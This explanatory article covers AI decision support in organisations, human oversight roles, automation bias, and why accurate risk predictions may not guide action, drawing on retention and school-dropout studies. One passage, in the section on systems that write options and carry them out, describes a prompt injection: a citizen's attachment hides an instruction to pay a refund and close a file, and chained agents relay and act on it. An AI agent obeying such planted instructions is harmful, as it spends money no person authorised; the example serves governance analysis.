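# Keeping humans in charge of AI-assisted decisions in organisations: actionable advice, automation bias and oversight

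## How AI takes part in an organisation's decisions

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate what will happen and to suggest what to do about it. For example, it can help a bank estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, a hospital identify which patients are developing sepsis, or a job centre predict which clients will struggle to find work. A person usually still makes the final decision, and software that informs or advises that person is called *decision support*. More than 60% of the US population lives in places where risk scores inform judges' decisions about defendants, according to a 2019 count cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

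Organisations keep a person to approve the software's suggestions partly because staff have information that the software lacks, and partly because someone has to answer for the result (in some fields the law requires it). But if a manager approves a thousand suggestions a month without reading them, the software has in effect made those decisions.

### One decision, step by step

An invented phone company has 100,000 customers on monthly contracts, who can leave at a month's notice. On the first of each month, a model estimates each customer's chance of leaving within three months. A retention manager has £50,000 a month to persuade customers to stay. Including staff time, a plain phone call costs £5, a call with a discount £50, and a call with a new handset £200. The budget covers 1,000 discounts, 250 handsets, or some mixture, and anything more expensive than a handset needs the sales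 director's approval. One of the customers is a Ms Hale.

The company holds *data* on her: her bills, her usage (down by half since spring) and a note of two complaints about poor signal at home. The IT department controls what goes into these records, which it designed for billing rather than for explaining why customers leave. Institutions collect most of their data for administration, as Liu and colleagues point out, and this shapes what they can predict. For example, widely used hospital tools predict a patient's future costs as a stand-in for the patient's health, because billing records contain costs.

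The model uses the data to make a *prediction*, an estimate of what is or will be the case. Ms Hale's score of 0.71 means she has a 71% chance of leaving. Whoever built the model, quite possibly an outside vendor, controls this step. Digitopoly's *A Simple Tool to Start Making Decisions with the Help of AI* (2018), a guide by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, distinguishes three kinds of data. Training data (here, past customers and whether they left) calibrate the model. The company enters input data (Ms Hale's recent months) when it wants a score, and gets feedback data later, once it knows whether she left.

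A *recommendation* is advice to take a particular action, such as "offer her the discount". Very often, a cut-off is used to turn a score like 0.71 into a recommendation. Liu and colleagues write X for what the organisation knows about a person, R(X) for the predicted risk, D for the decision and Y for the outcome. The rule is then to act when R(X) > t, where t is the threshold. An organisation can choose t by weighing the cost of a wasted offer against the cost of a lost customer, or its budget can fix t. Suppose the phone company spends its whole budget on a thousand discounts, and the thousandth-highest score this month is 0.62. Then t is 0.62, and Ms Hale is on the list. If the finance department had halved the budget, the cut-off would have risen to, say, 0.74, and she would have dropped off the list although nothing about her had changed. The finance department and whoever wrote the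 rule therefore control this step without ever seeing her name.

The manager knows that a new mast near Ms Hale's home starts working next week, thinks a discount is the wrong response, and decides to replace it with a call telling her about the mast. This is an *override*, a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Leaving Ms Hale off the list or calling someone the system had not selected would also be an override. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a medical example, in which a radiologist judges an AI finding to be inaccurate and a risk to the patient, and changes the report that the tool generated.

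Someone in the call centre carries out the *action*, and has more control over it than you would expect from the organisation chart, because a rushed call is a different action from a patient one. Ms Hale decides the *outcome* by staying or leaving, and the result enters the records that the company will use to train its next model.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) separates the steps because different people are responsible for them. The model's owner is responsible for the accuracy of the prediction, and whoever adopts a recommendation is responsible for assessing it rather than just approving it. In practice the steps can merge, and the law can then treat them as one. In a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice treated the credit score as the decision because the lender had simply adopted it.

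### When the system writes the options and carries them out

Systems like the phone company's used to produce a number or a ranked list. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now write the text to go with it. It could summarise Ms Hale's complaints, suggest why she is restless, set out several offers with a case for each and draft the message to her. The manager then chooses from the offers the system listed, and may never consider one it left out.

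The forecasting platform Metaculus runs bots whose instructions show the same change on a small scale. Before giving a probability, the language model has to write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, one scenario that leads to a no and one that leads to a yes, and then a rationale. Readers therefore get an argument along with the number.

*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), a paper on the economics of evaluation, starts from the idea that a decision needs a set of possible actions and a judgement about payoffs as well as a prediction. It then relays an argument by Cao and colleagues that generative AI can make plausible written work abundant while organisations go on checking it with methods suited to a smaller volume. For example, a manager who used to skim a thousand scores may now receive as many well-written memos.

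An *AI agent* also takes over the action. It plans a task and carries it out by operating other software, such as an email system or a payments tool. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that governance has to change when organisations move from assistants to agents. An assistant contributes to a decision that a human makes and carries out, whereas an agent replaces the human within a set scope, leaving people to design that scope and handle exceptions.

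Their illustration is a government grievance office that runs three agents. An intake agent reads complaints, a department agent looks up the file and drafts a reply, and an action agent can refund fees of up to 5,000 rupees. A citizen submits a scanned attachment containing an instruction to pay the refund and close the file, hidden in text that the software can read but a person cannot. The intake agent summarises the attachment faithfully, including the instruction. The department agent treats the summary as part of the file and requests the refund, which the action agent can pay. The office is about to pay a refund that no person has decided to pay, although no component has malfunctioned.

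Most uses of agents are less extreme. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a mixed arrangement where agents make most routine decisions and people handle exceptions, high risks and cases that depend on context. At the phone company, the agent would send the discounts itself and refer difficult cases to the manager.

### Where the person stands

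*Human oversight* means the arrangements that let people understand, check, correct or stop an AI system's part in decisions. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI name three approaches: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command.

A person *in the loop* approves each decision, as the retention manager does when going down the list line by line. If the manager is *on the loop*, the system sends the offers while the manager watches the figures and steps in when something looks wrong, such as when handsets start going to people who left last year. The sales director, who is *in command*, sets the goals, the budget and the £200 limit, reviews the results every quarter and can withdraw the system. Darapaneni and colleagues call a similar position "over the loop".

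You can quickly tell these apart by asking what happens when the person goes on holiday. The offers stop if the manager has to approve each one, but if the manager only monitors them, they keep going out and any mistakes go uncorrected. If the director is away, everything continues under the limits last set. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) bases its definitions on the difference between the approver, who is a necessary part of every decision, and the monitor, who can step in to correct one without taking part in them all.

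Approval gives the tightest control, but it is slow, and Darapaneni and colleagues warn that it turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high. In another of their examples, a person reviews some 300 loan-account proposals a day, which leaves about 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output while neglecting contrary evidence or one's own checks, makes this worse. Monitoring depends on attention, which fades, and a director who sees only totals will learn late about harm to any one customer. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest combining the positions according to the stakes. The phone company could let £5 calls go out unchecked, monitor the discounts and have the manager approve every handset.

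Writers disagree about what "human-in-the-loop" and "oversight" mean. In *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), human-in-the-loop means that people are actively involved, guiding or correcting the output as it is produced. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* reserves the term for systems where the AI drives the decisions and people intervene selectively, and calls ordinary decision support "AI-in-the-loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* defines an overseer as someone the organisation has prepared and put in a position to consciously monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. Someone who has to click "approve" on every case and does so without judgement is in the loop but is not an overseer. This definition is narrower than common usage, but such a person would not count as an overseer under any definition.

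One person can also hold several positions at once. *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats "user" and "overseer" as roles that the same person may fill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) finds this double role in everyday work with AI agents, which ask their users for approval as they go, so the person who wants the job finished also has to check it.

### How good the predictions have become

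AI forecasts of public events are now nearly as good as those of professional forecasters, at least when the best bots work as a team. The professionals' team still scored slightly higher in both spring and summer 2026. Metaculus tests this in a recurring tournament. Both sides answer the same questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. The platform merges ten professionals into one team forecast, does the same with ten leading bots, and scores the teams against each other. Zero means that they did equally well, and a negative score means that the bots did worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the record so far:

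| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Statistically significant win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap is too small to show by itself that either team is better (p = 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least this much more than nine times in ten). This does not prove the teams are equal, but it is consistent with the spring round, where Metaculus estimated with 95% confidence, over 99 questions, that the bots were between 4.87 points behind and 2.37 points ahead. Even a 4.87-point deficit would be much smaller than the 20-point deficit of 2025.

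The best individual humans still have an edge. In the summer round, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, according to Wilson. Which bots an organisation uses also matters a great deal, because a team of all 274 scored −12.08. These questions are about public events, which a bot can research in the news, whereas the phone company's model works from private billing records. The company would have to check that model's accuracy separately.

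Suppose the check goes well, and the 71% for Ms Hale is as good an estimate as anyone could make. The manager still has to choose an offer, or none, and go through 999 other names. At that point, the accuracy of the score matters less than whether the output helps the manager act well and whether the manager still makes the decision.

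## Why accurate predictions can fail to guide action

The retention manager knows that Ms Hale has a 71% chance of leaving. A customer could have that score because the bill is too high, because there is no signal at home, or because they are about to emigrate. A discount might keep the first customer, but it would do little for the second and nothing for the third. To choose well, the manager needs to know how much each offer would change Ms Hale's chance of leaving. The difference between the outcome with an action and without it is the action's *treatment effect*, which a risk score does not measure.

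Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, ask when an accurate forecast of an outcome is also a good guide to improving it. They quote an education researcher who said, "You don't improve things by predicting them better." In their mathematical model, even when the forecast is perfect, some other fact is nearly always more useful to the person who has to act.

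### A model of predicting and acting

The main example is a college official who wants more first-year students to return for a second year. Whether a student returns is the *outcome*, Y. It depends on *latent states*, which are facts about the student that the official cannot see directly, such as whether the student is overworked at a job, whether they understand the calculus that the course assumes, and how educated their parents are. The official learns about these states through *measurements*, such as a question about jobs, a diagnostic calculus test or midterm grades, but has the budget for only a few. The official can also take an *action*, which changes a state at a cost. Financial aid lets the student work fewer hours, and tutoring can help the student learn the calculus. No action changes the parents' education, though knowing it may improve the forecast.

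The official in the model also knows exactly how the states combine to produce the outcome, which real officials don't know. The model's official lacks only knowledge of the particular student.

A measurement M has a high *prediction value* if it allows accurate forecasts of the outcome. Formally,

V_predict(M) = −E[ℓ(h(M), Y)]

where h(M) is the best forecast anyone could make from M, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong forecast, and E is the average over all students. If each wrong forecast costs 1 and each right one costs 0, ranking measurements by prediction value is the same as ranking them by accuracy.

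The *action value* of M is the improvement in outcomes, less costs, from acting as well as possible on it:

V_act(M) = E[u(Y after action a(M))] − E[u(Y)] − E[c(a(M))]

a(M) is the best action given what M shows, u is the value of an outcome, and c is the cost of an action. The formula is the average value of the outcome when the official acts on M, minus the average value when the official does nothing, minus the cost of the actions.

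Midterm grades predict well because they reflect work, calculus and family background together. But for the same reason, an official cannot tell from bad grades alone whether a student needs aid or tutoring. A calculus test predicts less well, but an official who sees a student fail it knows to offer tutoring.

### Sixteen students

Liu, Barocas and colleagues work through a very small case. There are two latent states, and a student returns only if both are good. Each is bad with probability 0.25, independently of the other. The official makes one yes-or-no measurement per student and then takes one action or none. If we call the states "money" and "calculus", the numbers come out whole for a group of sixteen average students:

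| Money | Calculus | Students | Returns? | Action that would bring the student back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough | Enough | 9 | Yes | None needed |
| Lacking | Enough | 3 | No | Aid |
| Enough | Lacking | 3 | No | Tutoring |
| Lacking | Lacking | 1 | No | No single action |

If each returning student is worth 1 and aid and tutoring each cost 0.3 per student, an official with no information should do nothing, because giving aid to all sixteen students would cost 4.8 and bring back only three.

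With a perfect forecast, the official knows exactly which seven students will leave, but still doesn't know why. The best policy is then to give all seven the same help, say tutoring. Three of them return. The gain is 3 and the cost is 7 × 0.3 = 2.1, which leaves 0.9, or 0.9 ÷ 16 = 0.056 per student.

An official who knows only who lacks money will make worse forecasts. The sensible rule is to predict that the four students without money will leave and the other twelve will return. This is wrong for the three who have money but lack calculus, so the accuracy is 13 out of 16, or 81%. But the official can now give aid to those four students and nobody else. Three return, the aid costs 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, and the net gain is 1.8, or 0.113 per student. (Tutoring the other twelve would cost 3.6 and bring back three, so it isn't worth doing.)

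Liu, Barocas and colleagues call a measurement *pivotal* if it shows that changing one particular state would change the outcome. Here, the official could ask whether a student has money and lacks calculus. This is true of three students, and tutoring brings all three back. The gain is 3 and the cost is 0.9, so the net gain is 2.1, or 0.131 per student across all 16. But the measurement is a poor forecast. The official would predict that those three leave and the other thirteen return, and would be wrong about the four who lack money, so only 12 of the 16 predictions (75%) would be right.

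So ranking the three measurements by action value exactly reverses their ranking by accuracy. The same sums at a lower and a higher cost give this:

| What the official knows | Accuracy of forecast | Action value at cost 0.1 | At cost 0.3 | At cost 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the individual student | 56% | 0.088 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the student will return | 100% | 0.144 | 0.056 | 0 |
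| Whether the student lacks money | 81% | 0.275 | 0.113 | 0.063 |
| Whether calculus is the only thing lacking | 75% | 0.275 | 0.131 | 0.094 |

Helping all seven leavers costs 7c and brings back three students, so the perfect forecast is no use for deciding whom to help once c reaches 3/7, or about 0.43. Knowing who lacks money is useful until c reaches 0.75. The pivotal measurement is useful until c reaches 1, when helping a student costs as much as a returning student is worth.

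Pivotal measurements exist outside the model. A cough could mean COVID or a cold, but a bull's-eye rash points so strongly to Lyme disease that Liu, Barocas and colleagues consider it a better reason to treat than a blood test. They suggest that a federal Pell grant is similarly informative about American students. It indicates both serious financial need and good academic standing, so a student who has one is likely to benefit from more money.

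The result does not depend on the numbers in the example. Liu, Barocas and colleagues prove that, for any set of yes-or-no states and any yes-or-no outcome, a perfect forecast is the most useful single thing to know only if there is a *sufficient action*, one that produces the good outcome whatever a person's states. With only the forecast, the official would choose the same action for everyone whose forecast is bad. If that action isn't sufficient, it will fail for some of them. A flag that marks only the people for whom the action works would let the official get the same good outcomes without wasting the action on people it won't help, so the flag has a higher action value.

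The forecast usually isn't part of the best set of measurements, even when it can be combined with others, but there are exceptions. For example, if no student lacked both money and calculus, the official could combine the forecast with the pivotal measurement and give everyone the right help. Leavers who lack only calculus would get tutoring, and the other leavers would get aid.

The theorem guarantees that a more useful fact exists, but an organisation may be unable to discover it. A risk score built from existing records might still be the best information it can get. Field data are needed to show whether better information is available in practice and how much difference it makes.

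### Targeting by risk and targeting by response

Many organisations that have to ration help use *risk-based targeting*. They rank people by their predicted chance of a bad outcome and help those at highest risk first, as the phone company does with its thousand discounts. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2025) lists humanitarian aid, services for homeless people and early-warning systems in schools as other examples.

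Part of the appeal is that risk is easy to estimate, because the phone company already has records of who left. It has no record of any customer's treatment effect, because Ms Hale either gets the discount this month or doesn't, and nobody can observe both outcomes. The company can only estimate the effect for customers like her, most reliably by offering the discount to a random selection of customers and comparing the share who leave with the share among the rest. It can then repeat the comparison among heavy users, new customers and other groups to find out who responds.

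In *Retention Futility*, the marketing researcher Eva Ascarza (2018) used this method to test whether the customers at highest risk of leaving are the right ones to target. The study combined machine learning with two field experiments, which the American Marketing Association describes in *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for “Retention Futility”*. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to its renewal notice for some members, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit when they topped up. Ascarza then modelled how the response varied with what the organisations already knew about each customer.

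The customers most likely to leave and those most responsive to the offer were almost entirely different people. In Harvard Business Review's *Research* (2021), Ascarza reports that the two experiments covered more than 14,000 customers and found little correlation between risk and response at either organisation. At the phone company, the time since a customer last engaged with the company predicted leaving but had no bearing on whether the offer worked, while the amount of mobile data they used did affect how well it worked. The article also gives an example, based on a real arts organisation, of a gift that appears to have no effect on average. The gift makes recent visitors more likely to renew but makes people who haven't visited for a long time less likely to, perhaps because it reminds them how little they use their membership.

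Targeting the most responsive customers instead of the riskiest cut the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points, according to the American Marketing Association, and targeting the riskiest sometimes increased it. These comparisons are simulations on the experimental data, as Grewal (2019) explains in *Ascarza’s “Retention Futility”*. Neither organisation ran a second campaign under the new rule. However, *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* tested a similar approach in two field experiments. This approach ranks customers by how much the offer adds to retention and later income, minus the offer's cost, and the resulting campaigns were significantly more profitable than those based on competing models.

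An offer can also do harm. Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016), in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, ran an experiment with a South American mobile phone company that wanted to keep customers by moving them to plans that would cost them less. All the customers in the experiment regularly spent more than their monthly plan covered. Based on each customer's past usage, at least one of two bigger plans would have saved them money, so advice to switch was probably correct. The researchers randomly assigned 54,089 customers to get a phone call recommending these plans and offering $15 of extra credit a month for three months if they switched. Another 10,058 customers got no call.

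Over the next three months, 10.0% of the customers assigned to get the call left the company, compared with 6.4% of the others. In a group of 54,089, the extra 3.6 percentage points come to roughly 1,900 people. The company could easily have missed this by looking only at the 828 customers who accepted the offer. Of those, 5.9% left, slightly below the 6.4% for customers who got no call, but customers who accept an offer are probably happier with the company to begin with. The harm was among the 53,261 who didn't accept, of whom 10.1% left.

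Ascarza and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that the call broke a habit. Customers who had never thought about changing plans learned that it was easy, and some may then have looked at competitors. In support of this, 8.2% of those who turned down the offer later changed plans within the company, compared with 6.5% of those who got no call, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the kinds of customers who refuse. The other reason is that the call drew attention to how much customers were spending, which Ascarza calls "a wake-up call" in Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone*.

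The experiment shows how badly a risk score could have misled the company, although it did not directly test risk-based targeting because the company did not choose these customers by risk. Among customers whose usage was falling, the call raised the share who left by 4.6 percentage points, from 6.3% to 10.9%. Among those whose usage was rising, the increase was 2.4 points, from 6.6% to 9.0%. Without a call, the two groups left at almost the same rate, so a model that predicted who would leave would have been little help to the company in deciding whom not to phone. Ms Hale's usage has halved since spring, and a sales call might well make her more likely to leave too.

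### The Wisconsin dropout warnings

School staff use a risk score as a starting point and have many ways to help. Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. The system uses more than 40 facts about each state-school pupil in grades 5 to 8 and their school to estimate the pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time, then labels the pupil low, moderate or high risk. High-school counsellors use the labels mainly to decide which new pupils to look at first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with nearly ten years of data.

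The predictions sort pupils well. Among about 215,000 eighth-graders, nearly 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and under 70% at high risk. The system would correctly rank a pupil who graduated on time against one who didn't about 80% of the time.

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped pupils by comparing those just above and just below a cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity design. The system labels a pupil high-risk if the score, plus a small margin for error, is below 0.785. Pupils just either side of that line are nearly identical apart from the label, so if the label brings useful help, graduation rates should be higher just below the line. Perdomo and colleagues estimate that moving a pupil from moderate to high risk raised the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to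 11.6), and that moving a pupil from low to moderate risk raised it by 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

An effect of 5 points would be large, about the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the estimate is imprecise because only 1,888 pupils were close enough to the high-risk line to count, and the data are also compatible with no effect. The estimate also applies only to pupils near the line, so it doesn't show how the system affected those at much greater risk. Perdomo and colleagues also cite a randomised trial of early-warning systems in 73 Midwestern schools, which found slightly less chronic absence after a year but no effect on its other measures, such as suspensions and low grades.

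The sixteen students suggest one explanation, which is that a counsellor cannot tell from a high-risk label what help a pupil needs. Depending on the school, the label may lead to counselling, tutoring or something else. Perdomo and colleagues think it plausible that schools lack the guidance and resources to turn a warning into effective help, though they didn't study how staff used the warnings.

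Perdomo and colleagues also ask whether the state needs individual scores at all. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and local income. They then used each model to pick the 11% of pupils at greatest predicted risk, the same share that gets the high-risk label. Of the pupils picked using all the data, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked using only school and district data. The individual data improved the forecast, but they argue that this makes no difference to the benefit of helping the pupils picked. If help adds 5 percentage points to the chances of any pupil who is not already almost certain to graduate, it will produce the same number of extra graduates in either group.

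This argument assumes that help works equally well in both groups, which nobody has tested in a trial. The pupils picked by school data had better attendance and test scores, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest that these pupils might respond better to help because they are closer to graduating, though the opposite is also plausible. Targeting by school also misses struggling pupils in good schools. Targeting by school works in Wisconsin because disadvantage there is so concentrated that five schools produce 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying the finding to somewhere like New York City.

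### When a prediction is enough

A prediction can be enough to guide action when the effect of the action is already known. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares a policymaker who faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance with one who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The first needs to know whether dancing causes rain, which is a question about treatment effects. The second already knows what an umbrella does and needs only a forecast. The paper argues that an important class of policy decisions, which it calls "prediction policy problems", is like the umbrella decision, and that machine learning is particularly useful for them.

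This is compatible with the theorem. Carrying an umbrella is a sufficient action because it keeps you dry whatever caused the rain. The two papers differ mainly in how common they think such cases are. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues call these cases important, while Liu, Barocas and colleagues call the condition "strong and likely unrealistic".

A judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial is in a similar position to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The judge has few options, and jail prevents the defendant from committing crimes outside, whatever the motive. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, estimate that using an algorithm's predictions could reduce every category of crime while lowering the share of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail. But they stress that these gains depend on being clear about how predictions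 connect to decisions and which payoffs count.

Many organisations are somewhere in between, and for them the value of a forecast depends on how far one cause dominates. Suppose that half of the college's students lack calculus, but only one in a hundred lacks money. Of 200 students, 101 will leave, and tutoring would bring back 99 of them. An official who tutors everyone with a bad forecast gains 99 − 30.3 = 68.7. A pivotal measurement that identified exactly those 99 students would be worth 69.3, only slightly more. With the original sixteen students, the forecast was worth 0.9 and the pivotal measurement 2.1. The phone company could therefore rely on its risk scores if nearly everyone who left did so because of price, but its notes about poor signal suggest that this isn't the case.

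### Helping the people at highest risk first

A school or welfare office may also have moral reasons to start with the people at highest risk. If it ranks people purely by how much they would gain, it could give most of its help to those who would nearly have managed without it. Someone could reasonably prefer to rank by risk if they think a small improvement for a person in serious trouble matters more than a larger one for a person who is comfortable.

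This argument depends on risk scores being comparable between groups, and in Wisconsin they weren't. Among pupils whose real graduation rate was 80%, the system gave White pupils a predicted chance of graduating of about 35% and non-White pupils about 60%. A school that started with the pupils rated most at risk would have reached the White pupils first, although both groups were at equal risk.

Sharma and Wilder measured how much benefit an organisation loses by ranking people by risk. They used data from five randomised trials: large grants to very poor families in India, a US job-training programme, a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for chronic headaches, and small classes in Tennessee. In most of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to benefit more on average. But the estimates were very uncertain, and the job-training trial showed no visible relationship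 between risk and benefit.

They then compared the benefit of treating the people at highest risk with that of treating the people with the largest estimated treatment effects. In one version, the ranking used information about how each person's treatment had turned out. No organisation could do this, so the results are best read as an upper limit on what good estimates could achieve. Ranking by effect produced clearly greater benefit in all five trials. It still produced greater benefit in all five when they gave benefits to a person at the 75th percentile of risk twice the weight of benefits to someone at the 25th.

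Sharma and Wilder also calculated how strongly one would have to favour high-risk people for risk-based targeting to be the better choice. In cases where ranking by effect worked, they report that the person at the 75th percentile would need about 4.5 times as much weight, and usually more. That summary oversimplifies their results, because the required weight falls when the estimates are biased. They simulated bias by selectively deleting records. With the information actually available in the Tennessee trial, the required weight was about 12 times when 5% of the records were deleted, but only about 1.3 times when 35% were deleted. The calculation also assumes that the aim is to produce benefits. Sharma and Wilder accept that someone who thinks vulnerable people have a claim to help, regardless of how much they benefit, may be right to target vulnerability directly.

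The practical obstacle to targeting by effect is a lack of data. When Sharma and Wilder ranked people using only what an organisation would know beforehand, targeting by effect was significantly better in only one trial, on class sizes. In the grants and sore-throat trials, ranking by risk did at least as well at every level of bias, with no extra weight on high-risk people. The trials had too few participants, or recorded too little about them, to show who would benefit most. An organisation with data like that has little to lose by ranking people by risk, which tended to do better than choosing at random, though not by a statistically clear margin. The phone company has 100,000 customers and makes offers every month, so it could learn who responds by leaving a random selection of them without an offer.

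## What makes a recommendation actionable

Suppose the phone company runs that experiment for six months, testing phone calls as well as discounts. It now knows more about treatment effects than most organisations do, but the manager has a thousand names to get through and needs this knowledge in a form that helps with each one. A recommendation is *actionable* if it lets a particular person choose and carry out an action that is likely to improve the outcome, has a known cost and is within that person's authority.

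Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, report that research on explaining AI decisions has no agreed definition of "actionable", and that researchers tend to apply the word to their own methods on intuition. They propose that an explanation is actionable if people can work out from it what to do to change the decision. Their seven-item questionnaire for assessing explanations draws partly on fields with more experience of giving advice. Its sources include a tool for checking that patient leaflets identify at least one thing the patient can do, and a set of criteria for management research that includes whether advice is legal, cost-effective and based on cause and effect.

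Singh and colleagues tested the questionnaire online with 83 people, using made-up cases such as Tanya, an employee who a model predicts will resign. The answers agreed with the direct judgements of another 82 people, who rated explanations that set out steps to take as the most actionable. However, because the participants had no real cases to act on, the study only measured whether they thought they could act.

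### Five conditions

For Ms Hale, an actionable recommendation might be: "Phone her by Friday to tell her that the new mast near her home starts working next week. The call costs £5. In our test, 30% of customers with poor signal left after a call like this, compared with 39% after a discount and 42% with no contact." (The percentages are invented.) This recommendation meets five conditions.

The recommended action has to be specific enough for someone to carry it out and check that they have done so. "Strengthen the relationship with Ms Hale" is too vague. One member of staff might send her a birthday card and another might offer her a discount, and neither could show that they had followed the advice. The company couldn't test the advice either, because it would be testing a different action each time.

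The recipient must also have the authority to take the action. "Offer Ms Hale a £350 handset" is specific, but it exceeds the manager's £200 limit. The same recommendation would meet this condition if the system sent it to the sales director. Whether advice is actionable therefore depends on who receives it and on the organisation's decision rights, which are its rules on who may make, change or veto a decision.

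A recommendation is actionable only if the recipient has enough time and money to carry it out. Suppose a manager is told to "Give a new handset to each of the thousand customers on this month's list". The manager could approve any one of the handsets, but together they cost £200,000, four times the budget. A thousand phone calls may also be too much, since at ten minutes each they take 167 hours, about a month's work for one person. The company has to check whether the whole list is feasible, because checking each offer separately would miss the problem.

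A recommendation needs evidence that the action causes the improvement. "Give Ms Hale the discount, because 94% of customers who accepted one stayed" lacks that evidence, because those customers might have stayed anyway. "Get Ms Hale to use her phone more, because heavy users rarely leave" has the same problem. Her usage probably fell because she has no signal at home, and free data won't fix that. The evidence doesn't always have to come from an experiment. If she were leaving because of a billing error, the manager could reasonably expect a correction and an apology to help.

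Finally, the recipient must be able to compare the action with alternatives, including doing nothing. "Recommended: £50 discount. Confidence: 92%" lets the manager only accept or reject the discount. In the invented test, phoning 100 customers with poor signal costs £500 and prevents 12 departures, or about £42 for each customer kept. Giving them all discounts costs £5,000 and prevents three, or about £1,667 each. A manager who sees only the discount cannot know that it is poor value. A fire alarm needs no list of alternatives, but only because everyone already knows that staying in the building is worse.

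People may still ignore good advice. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that suggested, for each jobseeker, the employment programme with the best estimated treatment effect. Such a suggestion is much closer to what a caseworker needs than a risk score, but the caseworkers largely ignored the tool.

### A formal account of feasible plans

In *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity*, Van de Poll (2026) builds several of these conditions into a mathematical framework. The main example is a college that wants fewer teacher absences, more students completing their diplomas and better results when students leave. Managers can't set these outcomes directly, but they can change practices that may affect them, such as how staff record attendance.

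Each practice has a few possible *states*, labelled A1, A2 and A3. For attendance, A1 means paper records, A2 means staff enter attendance in a central system, and A3 means the linked system registers it automatically. A *transition* is the work of moving from one state to another, which takes money and staff hours. A3 isn't necessarily the best state, since it may take more money and staff hours than it is worth.

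A plan x = (s, ρ) has two parts. The first, s, is a target state for every practice, and ρ is the path of transitions that leads there from the present states. The plan is feasible if

ρ ∈ Ω and Γ(ρ) ≤ B

where Ω is the set of paths that the organisation's authority, technology, staffing and timing allow, Γ(ρ) is what the path costs, and B is the budget. So a feasible plan is specific, authorised and affordable by definition, and managers can compare it with the other feasible plans. The framework cannot supply the causal evidence, which has to come from elsewhere.

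The college's data cannot supply it either. The data consist of a questionnaire on 36 practices, answers from 13 teams, the ambitions of three managers and some indicative costs. Each practice can be in one of three states, which gives about 150 quadrillion possible combinations, and 13 teams are far too few to show what each practice does. The best of the models supplied with the data explained only about 1% of the variation in teacher absence.

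Van de Poll therefore demonstrates the method on six of the practices, with invented effects and a budget of €50,000. All six start at A1. They have 3⁶ = 729 combinations, of which 389 are affordable. Under one set of assumptions, the best plan makes these six transitions:

| Change | Cost | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Replace paper attendance records with a central system | €8,500 | 82 |
| Introduce separate follow-up when students are absent | €2,500 | 32 |
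| Set up a digital system for test results | €9,000 | 86 |
| Link test results to the student tracking system | €14,000 | 106 |
| Provide some ICT support, not always on time | €6,000 | 62 |
| Provide immediate ICT support when needed | €9,000 | 82 |
| Total | €49,000 | 450 |

In the model, this plan cuts absence from 8% to 4.95% and raises diploma completion from 65% to 75.25%. Both the improvements and the choice of plan follow from the invented effects. If better attendance records and absence follow-up weakened each other's effects instead of reinforcing them, the best plan would keep attendance records on paper and cost €44,000.

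The table is much closer to something a manager could carry out than "improve diploma completion", but it has gaps. The college would have to decide how fast "immediate" ICT support is before providing it, as van de Poll points out, and might then have to revise the cost. The calculation also leaves out limits on authority, staffing and timing, so the 389 plans are affordable but not necessarily feasible.

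A computer can easily check 389 plans, but not 150 quadrillion. For larger problems, van de Poll considers a genetic algorithm, which combines parts of promising plans, makes random changes and keeps the best results. On the six practices, it did not consistently beat picking affordable plans at random. When each method could evaluate 200 plans, both found the best one in 37.5% of runs. With 60 evaluations, the genetic algorithm found it slightly more often (13.5% against 12%), but on average random search came closer to the best plan in both cases.

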